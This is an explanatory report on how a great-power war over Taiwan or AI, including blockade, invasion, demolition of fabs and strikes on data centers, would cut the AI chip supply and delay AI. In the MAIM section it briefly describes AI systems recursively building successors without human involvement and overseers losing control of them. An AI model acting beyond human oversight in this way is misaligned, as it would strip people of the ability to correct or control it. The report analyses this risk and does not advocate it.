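# Great-power war over AI: what destroying chip factories and data centers would cost, and how long it would delay AI

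## What AI runs on, and what it means to set it back

A war between great powers, most likely the United States and China, could set artificial intelligence (AI) back by years without destroying civilization. They might fight over AI itself, because one feared that the other was about to pull decisively ahead, or over an older dispute, such as the status of Taiwan, and wreck AI's supply chain in the process. Either war could ruin fabs, the factories that make computer chips, and the data centers that use those chips. Companies and governments would still want better AI, but they would have far fewer machines to build it with and, for some time, little ability to make more.

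AI developers call the computing power that trains and runs their systems *compute*. It comes from specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the industry's size from company accounts, customs records and satellite images, describes these chips as the most important physical input to AI (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Making them is a long process that involves surprisingly few companies.

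### From a blueprint to a data center

Most AI chips are designed in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia's products made up about half of all AI chips sold and more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest, while China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. The American designers nearly always use the same foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

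TSMC cannot make leading-edge chips, meaning those that use the most advanced process in volume production, without a machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The machine weighs 165 tons and uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns, with details smaller than a virus, on a disc of silicon called a wafer.

TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in cars and household appliances, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. Published figures for advanced chips disagree. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested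 resource*, says TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, whereas Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 62%. The first figure includes TSMC's fabs abroad, notably in Arizona, and the second covers only Taiwan, but different definitions of "advanced" probably explain more of the gap. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, mainly in Taiwan.

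AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales were $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. In a war, where HBM is made would matter more than which company sells the most. Micron is American, but the two leaders are South Korean, and Bernstein could estimate their sales from the export statistics of three Korean provinces.

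The memory then goes to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them, which is too dense for ordinary packaging.

These steps also differ in how much slack they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the four big American designers took 80–85% of TSMC's packaging capacity for AI-type chips and, by late 2025, nearly all the world's HBM, yet only about 11% of leading-edge processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking gear used the rest. So if some leading-edge fabs survived a war, AI companies could outbid phone makers for their output. Packaging has no comparable reserve, and memory has a modest one because manufacturers can move production lines between HBM and ordinary memory. Kwon reports that SK hynix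 moved some from HBM to ordinary memory in 2026, when its newest HBM ran late. The reserve in processors is also shrinking as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a more advanced process.

After packaging, a chip must still be built into a working computer. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The chip then goes to a data center, most often in the United States, where it draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. The biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites account for an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

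China has its own, much smaller supply chain. American export controls bar Huawei from TSMC and from the best foreign memory, so Chinese fabs make its chips on older processes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. HBM is the tightest limit, with Nvidia's usable supply about 73 times Huawei's in 2026. The Chinese chain does have the advantage of not running through Taiwan.

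### The stock and the flow

AI developers need computing power to train models, to run them and to do the experiments that lead to new ones. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. When someone uses the finished model, chips process the user's words with all or many of the weights, and then do so again for each new word of the reply. One answer takes little computing power, but serving millions of users and running AI agents that work for hours takes an enormous amount. A shortage would force developers to choose between serving their current customers and training better models.

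Training runs have grown mostly because of new hardware. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones and 33% from training for longer. A halt in chipmaking would cut off the supply of both additional and better chips, which together account for about two-thirds of that growth.

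The *stock* of compute is all the AI chips already installed, and the *flow* is the number of new ones made each year. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is crude, since a chip's peak speed differs from its speed in use, but it allows different chips to be compared.

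Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were running, because chips take months to install; a longer lag would make it 12 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. The stock tripled during 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, compared with sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million. Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

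Because the stock of AI compute triples in a year, about two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Destroying data centers would therefore do a very different kind of damage from destroying fabs, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose the world starts a year with 20 million H100-equivalents and would, in peacetime, end it with 60 million.

| Damage on the first day of the year | Stock at the end of the year |
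|---|---|
| None | 60 million |
| Half the stock lost, chipmaking unharmed | 50 million |
| No stock lost, chipmaking stops all year | 20 million |
| Half the stock lost, chipmaking stops all year | 10 million |

In the second row, the world regains its pre-war stock in under five months. In the third, it loses no existing chips but ends up with a third of the compute it would have had. The second row is optimistic, since new chips need buildings and power, and a country whose data centers were destroyed might have nowhere to install them. The example also assumes that an interruption lasts exactly a year, though a destroyed fab could be out of action for much longer. Even so, losing production sets the world back more than losing existing chips, because while the stock grows this fast, most of the compute that will matter in a few years has not been built yet.

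Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The Persian Gulf states have announced very large projects, but in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that they would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers.

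Ownership of AI compute is even more lopsided than its location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A wartime planner in Washington would therefore have only a rough figure for the Chinese stock, despite knowing the size of the American one quite well.

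### What counts as delay

People who say that a war would "set AI back five years" may mean several things. The most useful meaning is a difference between two dates. Take some AI ability *a*, say, the ability to do a month of a software engineer's work unaided. Let T₀(*a*) be the date on which it would have arrived without the war, and T₁(*a*) the date on which it arrives after the war. The delay is then

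D(*a*) = T₁(*a*) − T₀(*a*).

If an ability would have come in 2030 and comes in 2034 instead, the delay is four years, however long the fabs took to rebuild. Nobody can observe T₀, so every estimate of the delay depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the war. The delay also varies by ability. For example, a war in 2032 cannot delay an ability that arrived in 2030. The delay could be negative if frightened governments spent so much on AI after the war that an ability came sooner than it would have in peacetime.

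Delay in this sense is a length of time, while a shortage of chips is a quantity and a slowdown in research is a change of speed. A shortage can slow research, and the slowdown then delays AI, but the size of the shortage doesn't by itself determine the length of the delay. Suppose a war at the start of 2028 halves the world's compute for four years, and AI research runs at half its former speed until 2032 and at full speed after that. Researchers would make two years' worth of progress in those four years, so everything due from 2032 onward would arrive two years late. An ability due at the start of 2029 would be only one year late. If the same shortage slowed research by only a quarter, the lasting delay would be one year.

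Losing compute would probably not slow AI progress in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller models, and other work that a government at war could push aside, so the world could lose a good deal of its compute before frontier research had to shrink. Better use of the same hardware can also offset some of the loss. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of the disagreement about the length of the delay is about how closely progress follows compute, which is harder to determine.

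### What bombs would leave behind

The length of the delay depends as much on what survives as on what is destroyed. People rebuilding a fab in 2030 would not have to reinvent the transistor or rediscover how to train a model, because the methods are in published papers and open code, with copies all over the world.

Many trained models would also survive a war. A model is a file, and developers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs. These models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2026 the strongest of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber skills that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anyone with a copy and enough working chips could keep running it. A war would therefore be unlikely to return AI to the abilities of some earlier year. It would make AI scarcer and delay the next advances, but people who still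 had the hardware could keep using much of what AI can already do.

Some of that hardware would be old, but AI chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that a leading AI chip typically trained its last frontier model 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Chips drop out of frontier training mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. If no newer ones arrived, developers would keep using the old ones for training until they broke.

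Of everything that might survive a war, engineers are the hardest to count on. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chipmaking, and that much of TSMC's edge reportedly comes from engineering talent and from knowledge held by a few people. If those people survived and could leave, they could start again in Arizona or Japan with most of what they knew. If China took the island, the essay argues, they would be unlikely to cooperate and Beijing would be unlikely to be able to recreate such a workforce. In that case, their knowledge would be of little use even if they survived.

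## How a war over Taiwan would stop its chip factories

The People's Republic of China has claimed Taiwan since its founding in 1949, long before anyone made advanced chips there. A war over sovereignty would set back AI only because the fabs are in the war zone, and China would have some reason to spare them because it would hope to govern the island afterward. A war over AI would instead aim to stop the fabs, in order to cut American companies off from Taiwanese chips.

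### Which war is likelier to come first

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters have mostly considered a war over AI and neglected the older dispute over Taiwan. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, the Chinese leadership considers invading or blockading Taiwan, but only because the United States has more compute. In a later scenario, China blockades the island in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

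According to the essay, China has been preparing for a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. It is building special barges for landing troops and practicing landings with civilian ferries, and its frequent exercises around the island could turn into a blockade at short notice. Its leaders may think their chances will worsen as growth slows and the population ages. Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. If superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, doesn't arrive until the 2030s, these reasons could lead to war in the several years before it does. The essay concedes that its argument is weaker for anyone confident that superintelligence will come before 2030.

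When the essay appeared, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance of one before 2030. The essay's author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet accordingly. The odds have since fallen. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the real-money market Polymarket, showed 13% in late July 2026, though some of the drop reflects the shorter time left. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026. A year earlier, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a similar 30% chance by 2030, and 41% by 2035.

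These are estimates of the chance of an invasion, not of the chance that the fabs will stop. The Polymarket contract pays out if China attacks to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, including small islands close to the Chinese coast. China could seize one of those without interrupting any fabs. A blockade wouldn't count as an invasion, but it could stop every fab in Taiwan. Markets on more limited kinds of conflict gave higher odds, according to the essay.

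American officials have also become less worried about 2027. That year drew attention because Xi reportedly told his forces to be able to take Taiwan by then, though the order concerned readiness and set no date for an attack. The US intelligence community's annual assessment, as reported in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), found that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. Anti-corruption purges have set back the Chinese military, leaving just two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs it. Chinese leaders also want to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government.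 One official expected 2028 to become quite tense if President Lai Ching-te wins again.

Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, goes further and calls the 2027 countdown a mirage. But McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, rate the likelihood of a Chinese attack within a decade as high unless Taiwan and the United States act quickly to restore deterrence. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs reviewed the available forecasts and found that many experts expect China to use some kind of force within ten years, while forecasters rate the overall risk of war as low. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "some kind of force" includes actions far short of an invasion.

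The October assessment is newer than any of the market prices above. It should lower the odds for 2027 a good deal and the odds for 2030 less, because the officials described a postponement. A later war would also be harder to classify, because AI would be more advanced when Chinese leaders made the decision and so more likely to figure in it.

### Whether AI gives China a motive

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that Taiwan's chip factories could give China a reason to act against the island. Because of export controls, the United States would lose more AI capacity than China if the factories stopped. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and would gain a lasting military advantage from it, they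 could see action against Taiwan as a way to both achieve unification and slow American AI development.

A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would also have reason to act before TSMC's fabs in Arizona can meet enough of America's demand, because stopping the Taiwanese fabs would do less harm after that. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging.

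Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add serious caveats. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Chinese decisions about Taiwan, and they don't know whether Xi thinks AGI is close. China has seemed more interested in practical uses of AI, such as robots, than in racing toward AGI. Its economy is also fragile, and its army has little combat experience.

In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese leaders wanted the island long before large language models existed, and they seem to be planning for an AI industry that doesn't depend on it. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Such a rule would be odd if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories.

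That is a good answer to the idea that China would invade to capture the fabs, but a weaker one to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who are mainly concerned with China denying the chips to the United States. Learning to live without Taiwanese chips would help China do that, since it would lose less by stopping the fabs.

The progress of Chinese AI companies is better evidence against the denial motive. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that most observers measure the American lead in months, and that China appeared to narrow it after May 2026, notably with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model in July. China's leaders have little reason to start a war to slow American AI while their own companies are keeping up. They might think differently if China's huge disadvantage in chips caused its models to fall further behind.

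It will be hard for the United States to reduce its dependence on Taiwan quickly. President Trump has said he expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, given shortages of labor and water. This dependence gives the United States more reason to defend Taiwan, which might deter China but also makes a war over the island more likely to become a great-power war.

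On present evidence, AI is more likely to affect when a war happens and how the two sides fight it than to cause it. But a war that began over sovereignty might become a war over AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says to expect attacks on fabs and data centers if leaders recognize the importance of AI during the fighting.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

A chip factory can stop even if no one attacks it. It needs skilled staff and a steady supply of electricity, gases and chemicals, and it relies on foreign companies for spare parts and help with its machines.

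The 2026 war in Iran tested some of this. After the United States began bombing Iran in March, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Its attacks on the Qatari gas complex at Ras Laffan cut off about 14% of the world's helium, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Simorre (2026) calculates in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Qatar also supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG) in 2025, equivalent to about 16% of the island's electricity. Those two percentages imply that gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's power.

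Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for flushing out chemicals, and they have no substitute for it. Taiwan had no helium stockpile, and Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese chip companies were starting to run short by the third week of the war.

Even so, the fabs kept running. The government found gas elsewhere and restarted two coal-fired generators, and worldwide foundry revenue reached a record in the second quarter. Shawn Kim, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had told Bloomberg that a disruption in the strait would not automatically halt chip production, though it could raise the cost of power and materials (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan coped because ships from other countries could still reach it. *Taiwan’s LNG security amid the Iran war* says chip production was unlikely to face a direct energy shortage unless China used the crisis to cut the island off.

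China's mildest option would be a quarantine. Its coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some away, while China described the operation as law enforcement. The first worry would be liquefied natural gas (LNG). *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Taiwan's LNG reserve at 12 days of consumption, compared with 140 days for crude oil. Coal stocks typically last about 49 days.

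Running out of gas wouldn't necessarily stop the fabs. TSMC uses almost 10% of the island's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, and more than half of the supply comes from sources other than gas. The government could keep the fabs going for a while if it were willing to cut off homes and other factories. But TSMC's local suppliers need power too, and the coal would last much less than 49 days if it had to replace gas. A short or selective quarantine would therefore be more likely to reduce chip production than to end it, and production could recover soon after China let the ships through.

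In a blockade, the Chinese navy and air force would try to close the island to all traffic. Finished chips could no longer leave, so chip companies abroad would be affected at once, even while the fabs were still running. The fabs would probably stop within weeks or a few months, depending on how the government rationed fuel and which materials ran out first. During the Iran war, chipmakers had only a few weeks' stock of the affected materials. China could stop the fabs sooner by attacking the power grid, which CSIS lists among China's options.

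A blockade could leave the fabs undamaged. If managers had time to shut them down properly, they could restart them after the blockade ended, although a sudden blackout would ruin many of the wafers in production. The blockade might also end in a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States could agree to loosen its export controls, or even to give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. The fabs would then run again, with some of their output or know-how going to China.

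An invasion would also put the buildings and the people in danger. US officials compare its difficulty to that of the Normandy landings, and the intelligence community says Chinese officials see a high risk of failure. China is believed to have concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it would have to win quickly. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) reports that, according to a Chinese analyst with connections in the navy, the goal was a successful invasion in 14 hours, while China thought the United States and Japan would need 24 hours to respond. Such a plan could go wrong in many ways, and a long battle would be much worse for the fabs than a short one.

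Even if Chinese troops captured the fabs undamaged, they would have trouble running them. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason say the most advanced machines might not work for even a day without someone managing them. Many of the people who know how to do that might have fled, or might refuse to help.

The machines also need foreign parts and service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make equipment that every advanced fab needs. If the US government banned them from dealing with the captured fabs, China could not maintain its existing machines, let alone keep up with newer ones.

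Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could keep up sanctions that hurt their own economies, and a ban on servicing these fabs would do those economies serious harm. Every industry that uses chips would be short of supply and would press for exceptions. Captured but undamaged fabs could stand idle for years or be back in partial use fairly soon, depending on what the US, Dutch and Japanese governments decide.

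How easily a fab could restart depends on what stopped it:

| What stops the fab | When it is likely | What a restart would take |
|---|---|---|
| No electricity | Long quarantine, blockade or invasion | Fuel deliveries, and repairs if the grid is damaged |
| No gases or chemicals | Blockade or invasion | Open sea and air routes |
| No foreign parts or service | Blockade or invasion | Open routes or, if China holds the fabs, permission from the United States and its allies |
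| No skilled staff | Invasion | The staff's return, or long training of new people |
| Damaged buildings and machines | Invasion or deliberate demolition | New equipment and perhaps a new fab |

A war over Taiwan could hurt American AI companies even if the United States stayed out of it. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that, according to the March intelligence assessment, the war would still disrupt technology supply chains and impose significant costs on the American economy.

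### Whether the chips protect Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan and elsewhere have hoped that the fabs would prevent a war, an idea known as the silicon shield. They argue that China won't attack because a war would wreck a supply of chips that its own economy needs, and that the United States will come to Taiwan's aid because it needs the chips too.

The part about China has become less convincing for AI chips. Export controls already keep these chips out of China, so its leaders have little reason to protect the supply by holding back. This is why Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe the shield as turning into a target. China would still suffer, since TSMC and other Taiwanese companies make chips for phones, cars and much else. But the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that such economic losses would determine whether China attacks. It argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the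 island were poor and agrarian, and that if China chose to use force, it would already have accepted those losses.

Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace* (2026) defends a revised version of the shield argument. Pham and Scholten accept that a large volume of trade doesn't prevent war by itself. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe, and afterward found other buyers for its energy. Conquest can even look like a substitute for trade when an army can seize and use the resource it wants, as Japan did with Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War.

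By that logic, a TSMC that could make chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs would invite an invasion, because China could take over the fabs and run them. But TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, which China can't seize by invading Taiwan. Pham and Scholten therefore think the whole network of suppliers, including TSMC, deters China. They compare it to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. On this view, the strongest deterrents are the chokepoints, where one company or country controls something that nobody can replace.

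A Chinese leader who hoped to gain a working chip industry by force would probably be disappointed, but the argument applies less to a leader who wants the island for national pride or wants to deprive the United States of chips. The chokepoints would help a leader whose goal was to deprive the United States of chips, since they would make it harder for anyone to restart the fabs.

Pham and Scholten also cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only as long as leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends heavily on a good, and expects to lose access to it, may decide to fight. The United States has used its control of chip technology to hold China back, and the more it does so, the less China stands to lose by going to war. A chokepoint can be used as a threat or as a sanction, but it deters less once the sanction is in force.

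### The proposal to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris took a harsher approach in *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal. They argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so the United States could no longer rely on convincing China that an attack would fail, a strategy called deterrence by denial. They proposed deterrence by punishment instead, which means convincing China that it would regret an invasion even if it won. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

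The central threat was to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss to paralyze its high-tech industries during the war and harm its economy for years afterward. The Communist Party, which has promised its people stability and growth, would be in serious trouble. McKinney and Harris suggested that an automatic mechanism might destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, so that Chinese leaders couldn't hope Taiwan's leaders would change their minds. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers.

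McKinney and Harris found a precedent in Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron ore mines if Germany invaded. They wanted to combine their own threat with others, including sanctions and a public plan for Taiwanese missile strikes on Chinese fabs. Washington would also assure China that it did not support Taiwanese independence, to make peace easier for Beijing to tolerate. They didn't think any one punishment would be enough. They acknowledged that their plan meant preparing to destroy vital Taiwanese infrastructure at great economic cost, but they considered that better than threatening a war between great powers.

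Later advocates of destroying the fabs put more emphasis on keeping China from gaining control of them. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared destroying them to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered in 1940.

The proposal drew a lot of criticism, much of it about credibility. The US Army War College hosted a discussion between McKinney and Harris and one of their critics, Eric Chan. Yadav and Reason doubt that Chinese leaders would believe the threat, or that it would stop them if they did. Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan would have strong reasons not to destroy the fabs, because any future recovery would depend on them and they would be one reason for other countries to help. An automatic mechanism would avoid that problem, but a false alarm could then destroy the world's most important factories.

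Others worry about how the threat would affect Taiwan itself. Yadav and Reason say that if Washington advised destroying the fabs, people in Taiwan might take it as a sign that American help would be limited. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in its critique that Chinese state media had already begun to talk about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in 2023. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and favors a simple embargo on chips for China instead.

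The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks demolition is unnecessary, because a ban on parts and service would make the captured fabs useless anyway. This is persuasive only if the ban holds, and political pressure could weaken it in a way that can't happen with demolition, which is certain and permanent. But the ban's large advantage is that the fabs could restart after a peace settlement, when the world would badly need chips.

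The threat has also become a much weaker deterrent since 2021. TSMC was then China's most important chip supplier, but export controls have since cut China off from TSMC's best chips. Although destroying the fabs would still hurt China's wider economy, it would now set back American AI developers far more than Chinese ones. If Chinese leaders went to war to slow American AI, Taiwan would achieve that goal for them by destroying the fabs.

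## Threats to sabotage a rival's data centers, and how they could lead to war

A government that feared a rival's AI could also attack, or threaten to attack, the data centers where the rival trains its models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats already shape the competition between the United States and China, and could keep both from rushing to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Some of their critics think such threats are more likely to start a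 war than to prevent one.

### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up military research of every kind, so the first country to have it might field weapons its rivals couldn't counter. With such weapons, it could dictate terms to every other country. Some, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence intact, while others would undermine it, for instance by tracking the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to strike back.

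The quickest way to superintelligence is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and runs in 10,000 copies. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The people in charge might also lose control of the result, which would threaten other countries as much as a rival's success would. A government therefore has reason to stop a rival's recursion whether or not it thinks the rival can manage one safely.

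A rival would probably find out about a project to build AGI in time, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, because the work takes huge data centers that satellites can spot, and intelligence services can spy on the developers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would see the program's site and act before the program succeeded.

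Data centers are also much easier to damage than to protect. No current defense can shield a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. According to this argument, a government that understands this will expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so it won't make one. That would delay superintelligence without a negotiated treaty.

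The threats escalate in five steps, starting with intelligence services spying on a rival's AI projects. The second step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run while hiding that anyone has interfered. Governments could then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them, and after that to physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is a wider conflict, with large attacks on many data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since the quieter methods should be enough.

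They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Developers should put big data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and AI systems might one day carry them out without revealing any secrets. Neither side should try to make its data centers invulnerable, because a country that feels safe from attack has less reason to hold back. The superpowers limited missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for a similar reason.

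### Whether a lead in AI would bring dominance

A threat to attack data centers makes sense only if falling behind in AI would be a catastrophe. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that it would be. In 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. China could also keep up by stealing an American model. A country that lagged in AI could probably still protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate.

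Mazarr is a political scientist at RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances and to reach some fields long before others. Turning it into a military advantage could take years, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment would give one country power over the rest.

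Another political scientist, James Fearon, wrote about nuclear weapons in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon argues that nuclear powers could thwart attempts to disarm them by taking countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

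Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a small lead in time can become a large lead in ability once progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. They note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about AI speeding up AI research, and they argue that no government can stake its security on those companies being wrong.

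So the dispute is mostly about speed. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of the feedback loop were arguably visible, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to building new AI. That makes the loop more plausible than it was when Wildeford and Delaney wrote, but it doesn't show that new weapons would quickly follow. Mazarr's objection is strongest on this point, because faster research doesn't necessarily speed up factories and test ranges.

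### Whether rivals would see it coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that MAIM relies too much on each country being able to follow the other's progress. Satellites can find data centers but can't detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model built with much less money and hardware than American developers were using. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it. Arnold counted at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models that China would have to watch, and thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate.

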